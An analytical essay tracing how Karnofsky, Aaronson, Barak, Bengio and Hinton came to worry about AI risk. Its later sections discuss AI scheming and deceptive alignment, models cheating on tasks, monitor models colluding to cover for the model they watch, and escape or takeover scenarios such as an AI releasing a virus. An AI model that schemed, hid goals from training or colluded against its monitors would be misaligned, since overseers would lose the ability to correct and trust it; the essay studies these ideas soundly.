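Karnofsky's forecast about how people would use AI has held up poorly. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, operate websites and work for long periods without asking anyone. Many work the way Tallinn described. A language model produces text, a surrounding program runs some of it as a command, and the model receives the result and produces the next command. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. A coding agent can ask for approval before each command, but approving commands is tedious, and many users let the agent run them without asking.

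He had also argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive its user, because its code would contain no instruction to maximise anything in the world. This was easier to believe when people wrote the code line by line. Developers now train large neural networks, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They cannot inspect the finished network and find the step where it scores the options.

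Karnofsky had anticipated part of this by 2016. In the Open Philanthropy document, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He had recognised both possibilities earlier but thought them unlikely. He had also told Tallinn that superhuman chess programs came from people writing the right algorithm, not from a program teaching itself the game from the rules. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules and reached superhuman strength.

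The claim that tools are safer has held up better. An AI system that only reports is still easier to supervise than one that acts, and it cannot do things like send an email by itself. Karnofsky had expected this kind of AI to be the default, but people now have to campaign for it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was arguing for it in 2023.

### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky attributes his change of mind more to what he learned about the experts whose silence had impressed him than to the technical developments.

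In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any really important topic would have a community of experts, and that the Singularity Institute's staff were not those experts. Because the people he considered experts had not endorsed the institute, he concluded that they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to publish them.

To illustrate this inference with invented numbers, suppose Karnofsky starts with a 50% estimate that a strong counterargument exists. He expects experts to stay silent 90% of the time if they have one, but only 30% of the time if they don't, because many would then speak up in support. Their silence raises his estimate to 75%. If he then learns that most of them have never considered the question, his estimate returns to 50%, because they would have been silent either way. This discovery removes a reason to doubt AI risk but doesn't add an argument for it.

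Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. GiveWell's new project for riskier giving, which became Open Philanthropy, began a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that the field's inaction did not come from justified confidence.

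Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same argument as the institute, only more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and did not find them compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it was important. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

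The last step was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, to which Open Philanthropy planned to send representatives. The reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad.

This is better evidence for the reasons explanation than most converts can offer, because Karnofsky had said in advance what would change his mind. In May 2011 he told Tallinn that he would need either to be persuaded on the arguments or to see a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. He then changed his mind after prominent people reacted in a way that he had not expected and that outsiders could also see.

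The condition was only half met, though, because one eminent researcher and a friendly reception are not a broad consensus. People who go to a conference about the risks of AI are also more likely than their colleagues to think AI is risky. Karnofsky drew a fairly confident conclusion from the experts' failure to say anything convincing, even though he had learned that their silence was uninformative. If AI researchers had hardly thought about the subject before 2014, their failure to produce a strong rebuttal within a few months did not show that none existed.

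### The "peer group"

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that no academic field was the home of expertise on AI risk. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He had once deferred to experts who had not commented on the subject, but he was now more inclined to defer to the community that was discussing it.

The second half of the 2016 document describes how his view of effective altruists changed. At first he found them interesting but largely irrelevant to his work. Later he noticed how many of them cared about GiveWell, and he eventually called them the closest thing his organisation had to a natural "peer group". They shared his aim of doing as much good as possible, so he thought they were unusually useful as collaborators and critics.

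In the early years, Karnofsky was suspicious of how much he liked the community. He thought that he and its members might both be overrating arguments expressed in a particular kind of language. He tried to become more like people with solid achievements and less like people who spoke his language but got little done, and he expected this to reduce his interest in the community. By 2016 he had given up the effort, because he had come to think that successful people were often too busy to consider such questions carefully.

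He says he came to think better of the community because its organisations lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected. Its leading researchers did not rely on tiny probabilities, and usually argued that the scenarios they worried about had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening. His own team had looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and had ended up with several of the community's favourites, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. He took this as a sign that the community's enthusiasm was a good guide to what he would find promising. But it could also mean that he had come to judge causes the way the community did, and we cannot tell which from his account.

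His reasoning is also circular. He began to see AI risk as a case of genuine early insight by the community, which raised his opinion of the community and made him more inclined to believe it had thought through its arguments, including those about AI. He openly acknowledges that these changes in his views drove each other. It is sensible to trust people more once they have been right, but in 2016 nobody knew whether the community was right about AI.

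### Friends and housemates

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether his social circle had influenced him. He said it had, but that it was a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute in Oxford and exposed him to more of the community's views. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved, and he had little social contact with anyone else in the community.

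Open Philanthropy disclosed closer ties in 2017, when it published its reasons for a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are important for judging the grant but less useful for explaining why Karnofsky changed his mind, because the disclosure came about two years after he had done so.

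Amodei also complicates the absorption story. He was on the 2011 call, where Karnofsky and Tallinn recorded him doubting that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what actually happened. A year later he commented on a draft of the critique. He later co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. So at least one of Karnofsky's important contacts was a fellow doubter who also became concerned. They may have influenced each other, or they may both have been watching the same progress in deep learning.

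Money doesn't explain the change well. Karnofsky was helping to decide where a large fortune went, and MIRI wanted his support far more than he needed MIRI's. Effective altruists did, however, bring GiveWell attention, donors and good job applicants, and he studied MIRI more closely in 2011 partly because of their questions about it.

Karnofsky's vocabulary changed first, his belief changed years later, and most of the change in his affiliation came after that. By 2011 he could argue in the community's terms but remained a critic, which counts against the idea that learning the language is enough. The order of these changes fits the reasons explanation reasonably well. But the reasons that moved him most concerned whom to trust, and he had learned much of what he knew about AI researchers from friends. Judging whose silence matters depends a good deal on whom one has met, unlike assessing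 a technical result.

### How far the field moved towards him

The institute's side also moved toward Karnofsky. MIRI fixed some of the faults he had criticized, and he lists this among the reasons he changed his view. Muehlhauser, who had defended the institute against him, went to work for Open Philanthropy in 2015.

The plan that Karnofsky attacked in his first objection has also lost favour. Few alignment researchers now hope to write down a complete utility function, prove that it is safe and switch the system on. Most work with existing models, training them on human examples and ratings, testing them, trying to correct any problems they find and testing again. This gives them the feedback that he said the institute lacked, at least while the systems are weak enough for people to survive their mistakes.

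His guess that good behaviour might come along with capability also looks better than it did in 2012. Developers trained chatbots to be helpful partly because unhelpful ones were of little use. But a helpful system can still misbehave when nobody is checking, so the institute's worry remains relevant, contrary to what he had expected.

His post probably deserves little credit for this shift, since deep learning would have made utility functions written by hand look impractical anyway. But plenty of alignment researchers today would agree with his first objection as he originally stated it. If we look only at how much Karnofsky's views changed, we exaggerate the community's influence on him.

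### At Anthropic

Open Philanthropy later paid for the study in which sceptical forecasters debated AI risk. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy states in advance which safeguards it will need when its models reach given levels of ability. He argued for similar promises in his 2024 report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

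Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February. Karnofsky led its development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version drops many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky advocated the changes and now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

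According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic reasoned that if it slowed down to add safeguards while its competitors carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead. The company also reasoned that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

These may be good reasons, and anyone could have learned them from two years of working under the old policy. But in 2015 Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk before he took a job that depended on it, whereas this time he publicly changed his mind about specific commitments after joining a company that those commitments restricted. That makes absorption harder to rule out, and the group that would have absorbed him is an AI company, whose interests differ from those of the community he criticised in 2012.

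## Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak: sceptical professors who took alignment jobs

Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak are theoretical computer scientists who publicly doubted the standard case for AI risk and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. Both are still professors, Aaronson at the University of Texas at Austin and Barak at Harvard. They came from universities, whereas Karnofsky had spent years directing grants before he joined an AI company. They also joined an AI company rather than the community that first made the case for AI risk, so absorbing their employer's views might have left them less worried.

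### Aaronson at arm's length

Aaronson, who works mainly on quantum computing, had known about Yudkowsky and the people around him since about 2005. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he responded to a book by Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI and other technologies to let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson granted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but he thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. On a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly be thousands of years away.

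He also doubted that anyone could do anything about it yet, because people knew so little about a future superintelligence that any attempt would probably be useless or make things worse. Someone can believe this and still accept most of the argument for AI risk.

In 2022, readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Amused by the hypothetical, he replied that he would need a technical problem, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to solve. He did not mention danger as a condition. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

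In *OpenAI!* (2022), Aaronson announced that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI and explained why he had become more hopeful about alignment research. One reason was Paul Christiano, whom he had taught as an undergraduate at MIT and whose course project had become their joint paper on quantum money. Christiano had left quantum computing for AI safety, helped start OpenAI's safety group, and brought in ideas from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. One result in complexity theory is that a weak computer can question a powerful one it doesn't trust and so confirm answers to problems far too hard for the weak one to solve. People supervising an AI system cleverer than they are would like to check its answers in the same way. Aaronson found that the safety researchers he met were more enthusiastic about this connection than he was.

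The bigger reason was GPT-3, a language model, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. They made worrying about general AI seem prudent to Aaronson instead of like science fiction, and researchers could test their ideas on them. He later dated his change of mind about the speed of AI to the pandemic, before Leike wrote to him. That order fits the reasons explanation, and anyone could see the systems that had impressed him. Christiano's example probably had less effect on Aaronson's beliefs, since Christiano had been working on AI safety for years while Aaronson, his former professor, stayed out of the field.

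But Aaronson also admitted to waiting until he could justify the subject to anyone who might criticise him. He thought the wait was principled, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the scientific mainstream, but he conceded that this defence might be self-serving. So social pressure had helped keep him sceptical. When GPT-3 made the subject respectable, he could take it seriously with less risk to his reputation.

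### Reform alignment

Five months into the job, Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), in which he accepted part of the jibe that alignment is a religion and divided it into two branches named after those of Judaism. He called Yudkowsky and MIRI Orthodox, and counted himself as Reform, along with what he took to be a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

On Aaronson's account, the Orthodox fear a system that deceives people while it works to destroy them, and they expect it to go from seeming harmless to being lethal within hours or days. They see little value in studying existing models or persuading the public, and feel they must reject the norms of mainstream science because it moves too slowly. Reformers worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI, and they expect a slow disaster that informed observers see coming for decades. They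 study existing models to get feedback, and they want the support of the public and mainstream scientists. They think AI risk is closely connected to war and politics, and that even a very intelligent system would need electricity, equipment and probably human allies. They also fear "pivotal acts", drastic steps to stop anyone from building a misaligned AI, such as using an aligned one to run worldwide surveillance.

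Insiders disagreed about whether Aaronson understood the position he was rejecting. Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, wrote that a talk Aaronson gave that month was far better than any he himself had given in years of lecturing on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, answered Aaronson's Reform post point by point and judged four of its eight contrasts unfair to the Orthodox. He wrote that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a transition lasting six months, and that the Orthodox would love to have the support of mainstream science. He added that they know an AI needs a power supply, but think a clever one could get it by pretending to be nice.

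Kokotajlo thought the other four contrasts were roughly right, and on those he defended the Orthodox side. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that people would use AI to destroy the world before AI could do it unaided, and he thought the risk from unaligned AI was a lot higher. So Aaronson really did disagree with insiders, though he also described them wrongly in some respects.

### Not terrified

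In early 2023, Aaronson's rationalist friends in the Bay Area kept asking him why he wasn't more terrified of AI, and how he could defend OpenAI's existence. He gave what he called an emotional answer in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and he did not want to fear a mind merely because it was alien and smarter than he was.

He also argued against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a superintelligence obsessed with making paperclips could exist, but doubted that people would build one by accident. He argued that education had generally improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the Allies had won the Second World War partly because the more moral side attracted better scientists. A reader replied that the Red Army had done most of the fighting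 against Germany, for a totalitarian state. Yudkowsky objected that all the evidence came from humans, who share emotions and culture that a machine might lack. Aaronson agreed that the evidence was all human, but said he was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about learning anything about future AI by sitting and thinking.

In the same essay, Aaronson gave about a 2% probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play such a role in saving humanity. He favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he joked that he had arrived at the 2% by taking the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of 50%, which his rationalist friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which all his other friends would. The joke is weak evidence of how he reached his estimate, but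 a probability calculated this way would rise whenever his other friends became more worried, even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

Aaronson's work at OpenAI didn't depend on the number. One project was watermarking, a way to recognise text written by a language model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program normally uses random numbers to pick one. In Aaronson's scheme, the numbers only look random and come from a function with a secret key. Readers don't notice the difference, because each word still appears about as often as its probability predicts. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a long enough passage match the function more closely than chance would explain. Watermarking helps against spam, propaganda and cheating students, whether or not AI could ever kill everyone.

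### Aaronson after OpenAI

Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years rather than one. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years for his research at Texas, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he said the money would pay for a group of students and postdocs, who would also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. Funding from the community's best-known donor made him an insider more clearly than the OpenAI job had.

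In February 2026 Aaronson hosted a talk at his university by Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hosting Soares doesn't mean agreeing with him, but when MIT students asked Aaronson that year for an optimistic vision of 2050, he told them in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050* that many of his friends were terrified of where AI was leading and were "probably correct to be terrified". He said the possible outcomes included superintelligences treating people as people had treated the dodo.

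The good outcome he described to the students was a single superintelligent AI that meets everyone's material needs and stops people from harming each other or building a bad AI that could overthrow it. He said he would accept this "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives. In 2022 he had listed an aligned AI policing the world among the Orthodox ideas that Reformers feared. The students had asked him to be optimistic, and he was describing an outcome rather than recommending a way to reach it. Even so, he had moved a long way towards the Orthodox view of what is at stake.

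Aaronson's beliefs changed in two stages. Before OpenAI hired him, he had already come to think powerful AI might arrive soon. He endorsed his friends' terror only after the job and the grant, which is the order we would expect from absorption. But he had known rationalists for years and had resisted them in 2023, when they pressed him directly. AI systems also improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and he told the students that these systems now exceeded what many science-fiction writers had imagined. He has not given a new probability to compare with the 2%, so we can't tell how much of the change is in his estimate and how much is in his tone.

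Aaronson took an alignment job but only partly adopted the AI-risk community's vocabulary. He uses its terms when he argues about orthogonality and p(doom), but he made up his own labels for its factions.

### Barak and Edelman's case against an AI takeover

On or about the day Aaronson published his Reform post, Barak told him about a long essay with a similar outlook. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman conceded more than most critics do. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science over the next few decades, and accepted for the sake of argument that someone might build an AI that plans years ahead.

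They called a goal long-term if it requires planning across many years and many people, on a scale similar to taking over the world. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, an AI with short-term goals can act, for example by driving cars or trading shares.

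Barak and Edelman argued that people would lose control to a powerful AI with long-term goals only if such AIs were far more useful than any other kind in several key domains. Otherwise, the people resisting a hostile AI would have other AIs as their own engineers, hackers and advisers. They asked readers to imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has AI engineers and a human chief executive.

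They backed the human mainly because the world is hard to predict. Good weather models beat simple ones over a few days but lose that advantage further ahead, because too much depends on chance. They thought intelligence similarly has diminishing returns for long-range plans. As evidence, they cited Swedish army test scores. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argued, companies would pick their leaders from the top 0.1%.

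They also thought people could get most of the benefit of a long-term system without its goals, by extracting useful parts from it or having it explain a plan for people to check. They doubted that an AI could improve itself without limit by rewriting its code, since performance seemed to depend heavily on the amount of data and computing power used in training.

Barak and Edelman also expected developers to train many powerful systems on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, because in reinforcement learning a system rewarded only at the end of a long task learns little if most attempts fail along the way. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

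They argued that a system trained this way would reliably develop a long-term goal only if the goal helped with the short task. If GPT-3's goal were to maximize its total score over a whole passage, it might start repeating "blah". The first few would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict, so the scores would stay high indefinitely. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

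They concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and that safety researchers should put more effort into powerful systems with short horizons, which could also monitor other AIs.

The Swedish figures are weak support for this. They compare people within a narrow range of ability, so they are little evidence about a machine far outside that range. A scheming AI also doesn't have to foresee the next ten years, since it can revise its plan along the way, as politicians do. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one winning strategy, so the essay would have to show that every possible strategy fails.

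The argument about training has a different weakness. If a system acquires a long-term goal during training, it has a reason to do well on the short tasks so that further training doesn't change that goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, and good results would not show that it had no such goal. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman granted that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident, but they thought preventing this would be easier than aligning a system built to have such goals.

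### Barak inside OpenAI

By early 2025, Barak was on OpenAI's alignment team. In a LessWrong post that January, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argued that AI safety would not solve itself and that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. In July he asked LessWrong readers for suggestions for a course on AI safety, which he taught at Harvard that autumn. In September he posted a "non-review" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

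Barak gives the fullest statement of his later views in *It's 2030 and we fucked up* (2026), where he considers how AI might go very badly. In the main scenario of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes, releases a virus, and gains computing power and resources from people desperate for a cure. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because its AI systems become more capable in a series of steps, with no sudden jump. Each system helps to build its successor, until a misaligned one ensures that the next is even more misaligned. He thinks this has become less likely but doesn't think anyone can fully rule it out.

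He is hopeful because of what he calls "bounded misalignment". Current models make things up, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, but their failures are related to the task. A model might follow the letter of an instruction while ignoring its purpose, but in his view it does not pretend to do the job while secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

This matters because AI companies regularly use one copy of a model to monitor another. In a LessWrong comment, Barak wrote that he would never ask a student to supervise their own twin's exam, but he thinks the arrangement works for models because the monitor does its assigned task, which is to report on the other copy. Developers can add more monitors with varied instructions in case one misses something. But if the models shared a hidden goal, 100 monitors would be no better than one, because they would all cover for the model they were watching.

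Barak says that bounded misalignment is his impression, and that he has neither defined it precisely nor proved it. One difficulty is that monitors that colluded well would also report no collusion. His answer is to monitor models throughout training, to catch scheming while they are still bad at it. That should work if the ability to scheme develops gradually, but it would not catch a model that was already good at hiding a goal when it first acquired one.

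In 2022, Barak and Edelman left open the possibility of building AI that could "conceive and execute long-term plans", but argued that it would have no competitive advantage in doing so. In 2026, Barak used the same words to describe an existing OpenAI model, which had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. By the 2022 definition, refuting the conjecture is still a short-term goal, because mathematicians can check a proof on its own merits. Barak argued that even a model this capable showed no sign of scheming.

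His view of what intelligence can do in a contest has changed more. The 2022 essay expressed scepticism about strategies too clever for people to understand. In 2026 he wrote that a player with a significant advantage in intelligence could predict an opponent's strategy and use ones the opponent doesn't know about. He drew the hopeful conclusion that defenders with more computing power than attackers could win, but the same reasoning would favour a misaligned AI smarter than the people trying to stop it. He now relies much more on AI monitors being loyal.

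He has also become less dismissive of AI deception. Commenting on Aaronson's 2023 essay, he wrote that since AI could not do even simple tasks perfectly, there was "no way" it would be anywhere near 100% successful at deceiving people. Three years later he wrote that scheming might emerge as models improve, and that testing for it would get harder. But he has not moved very far towards the community's view. He is still an optimist, he worries a great deal about a few people using AI to seize power, and he guesses that any disaster would have many causes at once.

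Barak's vocabulary has changed more. The LessWrong version of the 2022 essay had a note warning the forum's readers about its different style. He now writes about scheming, reward hacking and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction). Aaronson joked in 2022 that after posting to LessWrong, Barak would be living in a rationalist group house in Oakland within six months. Barak is still at Harvard, but he had published 18 posts on the forum by the end of January 2026.

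### What the jobs changed

A job at an AI company can affect what people are willing to say. Aaronson signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, and while working there he publicly endorsed a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, on planning for general AI. He sounded calmer while OpenAI employed him than after a safety donor began funding his group, but he was already calm before OpenAI hired him, so the company can't have caused his calm.

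Several of Barak's positions suit his employer. He wants companies to keep releasing powerful models widely, prefers narrow restrictions to broad ones, and is wary of measures that reduce competition between AI providers. He calls himself "obviously biased". But he takes loss of control more seriously than he did in 2022, which we would not expect if the job were merely making him play down the danger. He also thinks a verified pause in AI development should be an option for governments.

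Barak says that at OpenAI it does not feel as if safety staff lack power, but he declines to argue the point and does not expect outsiders to take the company's word for it. He also says that people in a lab learn more from running their own experiments than they would from reading all its internal information. If so, the job may have given him good reasons that no outside critic can check. He has changed his mind somewhat while exposed to both new colleagues and new evidence, and we cannot tell from his posts how much each influenced him.

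The jobs are poor evidence that either man had been converted, because practical alignment work does not require a belief in catastrophe. A slide from a talk by Aaronson (2023), in *Reform AI Alignment*, reads "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" He had also written that if AI remained a set of tools, AI safety would still matter as aviation safety does. In 2022, when Barak and Edelman were arguing that AI would not take over, they proposed monitoring other AIs as one use for short-term systems.

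## Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton: what moved them to concern

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed about AI in the first months of 2023. Neither had a job in AI safety at the time; Bengio led a deep-learning institute in Montreal, and Hinton worked at Google. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Neither needed the AI safety community for money, readers or standing. If they reached its main conclusion without first being drawn into it, absorption into that community can't explain their alarm.

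### What they said before 2023

In January 2015 all three signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter supporting research on making AI systems do what people want. Karnofsky thought this letter too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, so signing it is weak evidence of what the signatories believed.

Bengio was clearer a year later, when Knight asked him about Elon Musk's warnings for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). He said that some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress. He answered the fear that an AI might improve itself beyond anyone's control by saying that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He agreed that people should discuss AI's eventual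 consequences, but he had publicly rejected one of the main arguments for AI risk, so he was a mild critic.

Hinton was never really a critic. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking to Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. He expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and put himself in "the camp that is hopeless", by which he meant that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of her biological hardwiring, but there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

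In 2015 Hinton already accepted one of the most disputed steps in the argument, but thought the problem was at least 55 years away. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) names him among ten reputable researchers as evidence that concern about AI was not limited to cranks.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told interviewers that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to it.

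Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the two main reasons Hinton gave in a talk that week. First, language models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet by his estimate they contain about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Second, a company can run many identical copies of a model on different computers, train each on different data, and then give every copy the resulting changes. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

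Bengio (2023), in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, repeats the second argument and puts the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. If a model has 100 billion connection strengths, each stored in 16 bits, a person speaking at that rate would need about 1,300 years to read them all out. One computer can copy them to another over a fast link in a few minutes.

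Hinton's second reason is strong evidence that digital systems could come to know far more than people. His first is harder to interpret. Language models train on much more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their knowing more facts does not show that they learn better than a brain from the same experience. Neither reason is about what a machine would do with its knowledge. On that question, Hinton argued that someone would sooner or later let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that a system would quickly find control a useful subgoal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

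Hinton's own account may make the change look larger than it was. According to the New Statesman, he explained that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. But in 2015 he was already talking about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than people. The clearest change between 2015 and 2023 is in how soon he expected it, and language models are a reason for that change that anyone could examine. He had met Bostrom, but a meeting eight years earlier does not explain a sudden change in 2023.

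### Bengio and ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, and concluded that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to build into neural networks for years. Within a month or two he was impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, and he thought its makers had probably changed little besides the amount of computing power and data. He had argued in his papers that systems like these lacked some ingredient needed for reasoning, so the improvement was evidence against his own position. He was also working on a method he thought might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

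His 2016 interview makes this account more credible. He told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and that researchers were "still far from that". ChatGPT came close, since it could do this for most paragraphs. He had described an ability he thought machines lacked, and it arrived decades earlier than he expected, though he had not offered it as a test of whether to worry about extinction.

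During the winter and spring he also came to worry about misuse, because people could cheaply adapt a harmless model for a malicious purpose or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He writes that he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By his account, most of his detailed engagement came after he had started to worry.

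Much of the 2023 post is about why this was painful. Researchers want to believe their work does good, so they are quick to accept reassuring arguments, and Bengio thinks he did this himself. The explanation could apply to any AI researcher who is still calm, which makes it convenient for someone who has become worried. Bengio partly allows for this by saying his own thinking is probably still biased and asking people on both sides to examine the motives behind their certainty.

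He also had a grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote the post. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had already known some of the arguments from books and conversations, but had not taken them seriously until he thought about the futures of his children and grandchild. This does not fit either explanation well, because love for a child is neither evidence about AI nor social pressure from the safety community. It might explain why he paid attention to arguments he had known for years, but it can't explain why his estimate of the time left became so much shorter.

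### What Bengio had already heard

Bengio is not a clean test because the community had been in contact with him since at least 2016. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, was then a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory. In a comment on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), Krueger wrote that he had spoken to Bengio about AI risk several times and that Bengio had "moved". Under a 2017 forum post, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" at a conference three years earlier. Another said that Krueger ran safety meetups at MILA and had helped interest Bengio in the subject.

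Those comments are secondhand, but Bengio confirmed the general picture. In January 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that the discussions of safe AI had made a strong impression on him and that he had found Stuart Russell's proposals inspiring. He agreed that he had thought less about safety before the conference, and said he had not really known the community. He signed the conference's principles, although he doubted that anyone could be "assured" of aligning an AI with human values.

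Open Philanthropy then announced a safety grant of $2.4 million over four years in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), of which $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal. It reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on safety and its own, and expected him to become a valuable member of the safety research community. In 2019, Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication. His 2023 post discusses the book but does not mention the conference or the grant.

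Part of Bengio's affiliation therefore changed more than five years before he became alarmed. Absorption predicts that order but does not easily explain the long gap. His share of the grant was $400,000 a year, which he said was all he could use for safety work, and the funder thought his institute was already fairly well funded. He kept his job and his research programme. He says that Russell's book made him more aware of the risk but did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course, and that he was glad other people studied safety while he carried on with his own work. The meetings, students, book and grant did not alarm him for several years, which suggests that they were not enough to convert him without further evidence.

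The earlier contact probably still mattered. Someone who had never heard the case for AI risk could have seen ChatGPT as just an impressive product. Bengio already knew what Russell thought would follow from human-level AI, so he only had to change his mind about when it would arrive. The community may have supplied much of the argument, and the new systems then made it urgent.

### Answering the objections

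By 2024 Bengio had debated the subject many times. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answers 13 positions, from "AGI is impossible" to the complaint that AI risk is a form of Pascal's wager. (AGI means AI about as good as a human expert at nearly all mental work.)

In one answer, he reverses what he had told Knight about self-improvement. He argues that if a company trained an AI that matched the best human AI researchers, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and they might produce something much more capable within months. His 2016 reply described how machines learned at the time, but did not show that a machine could never do research.

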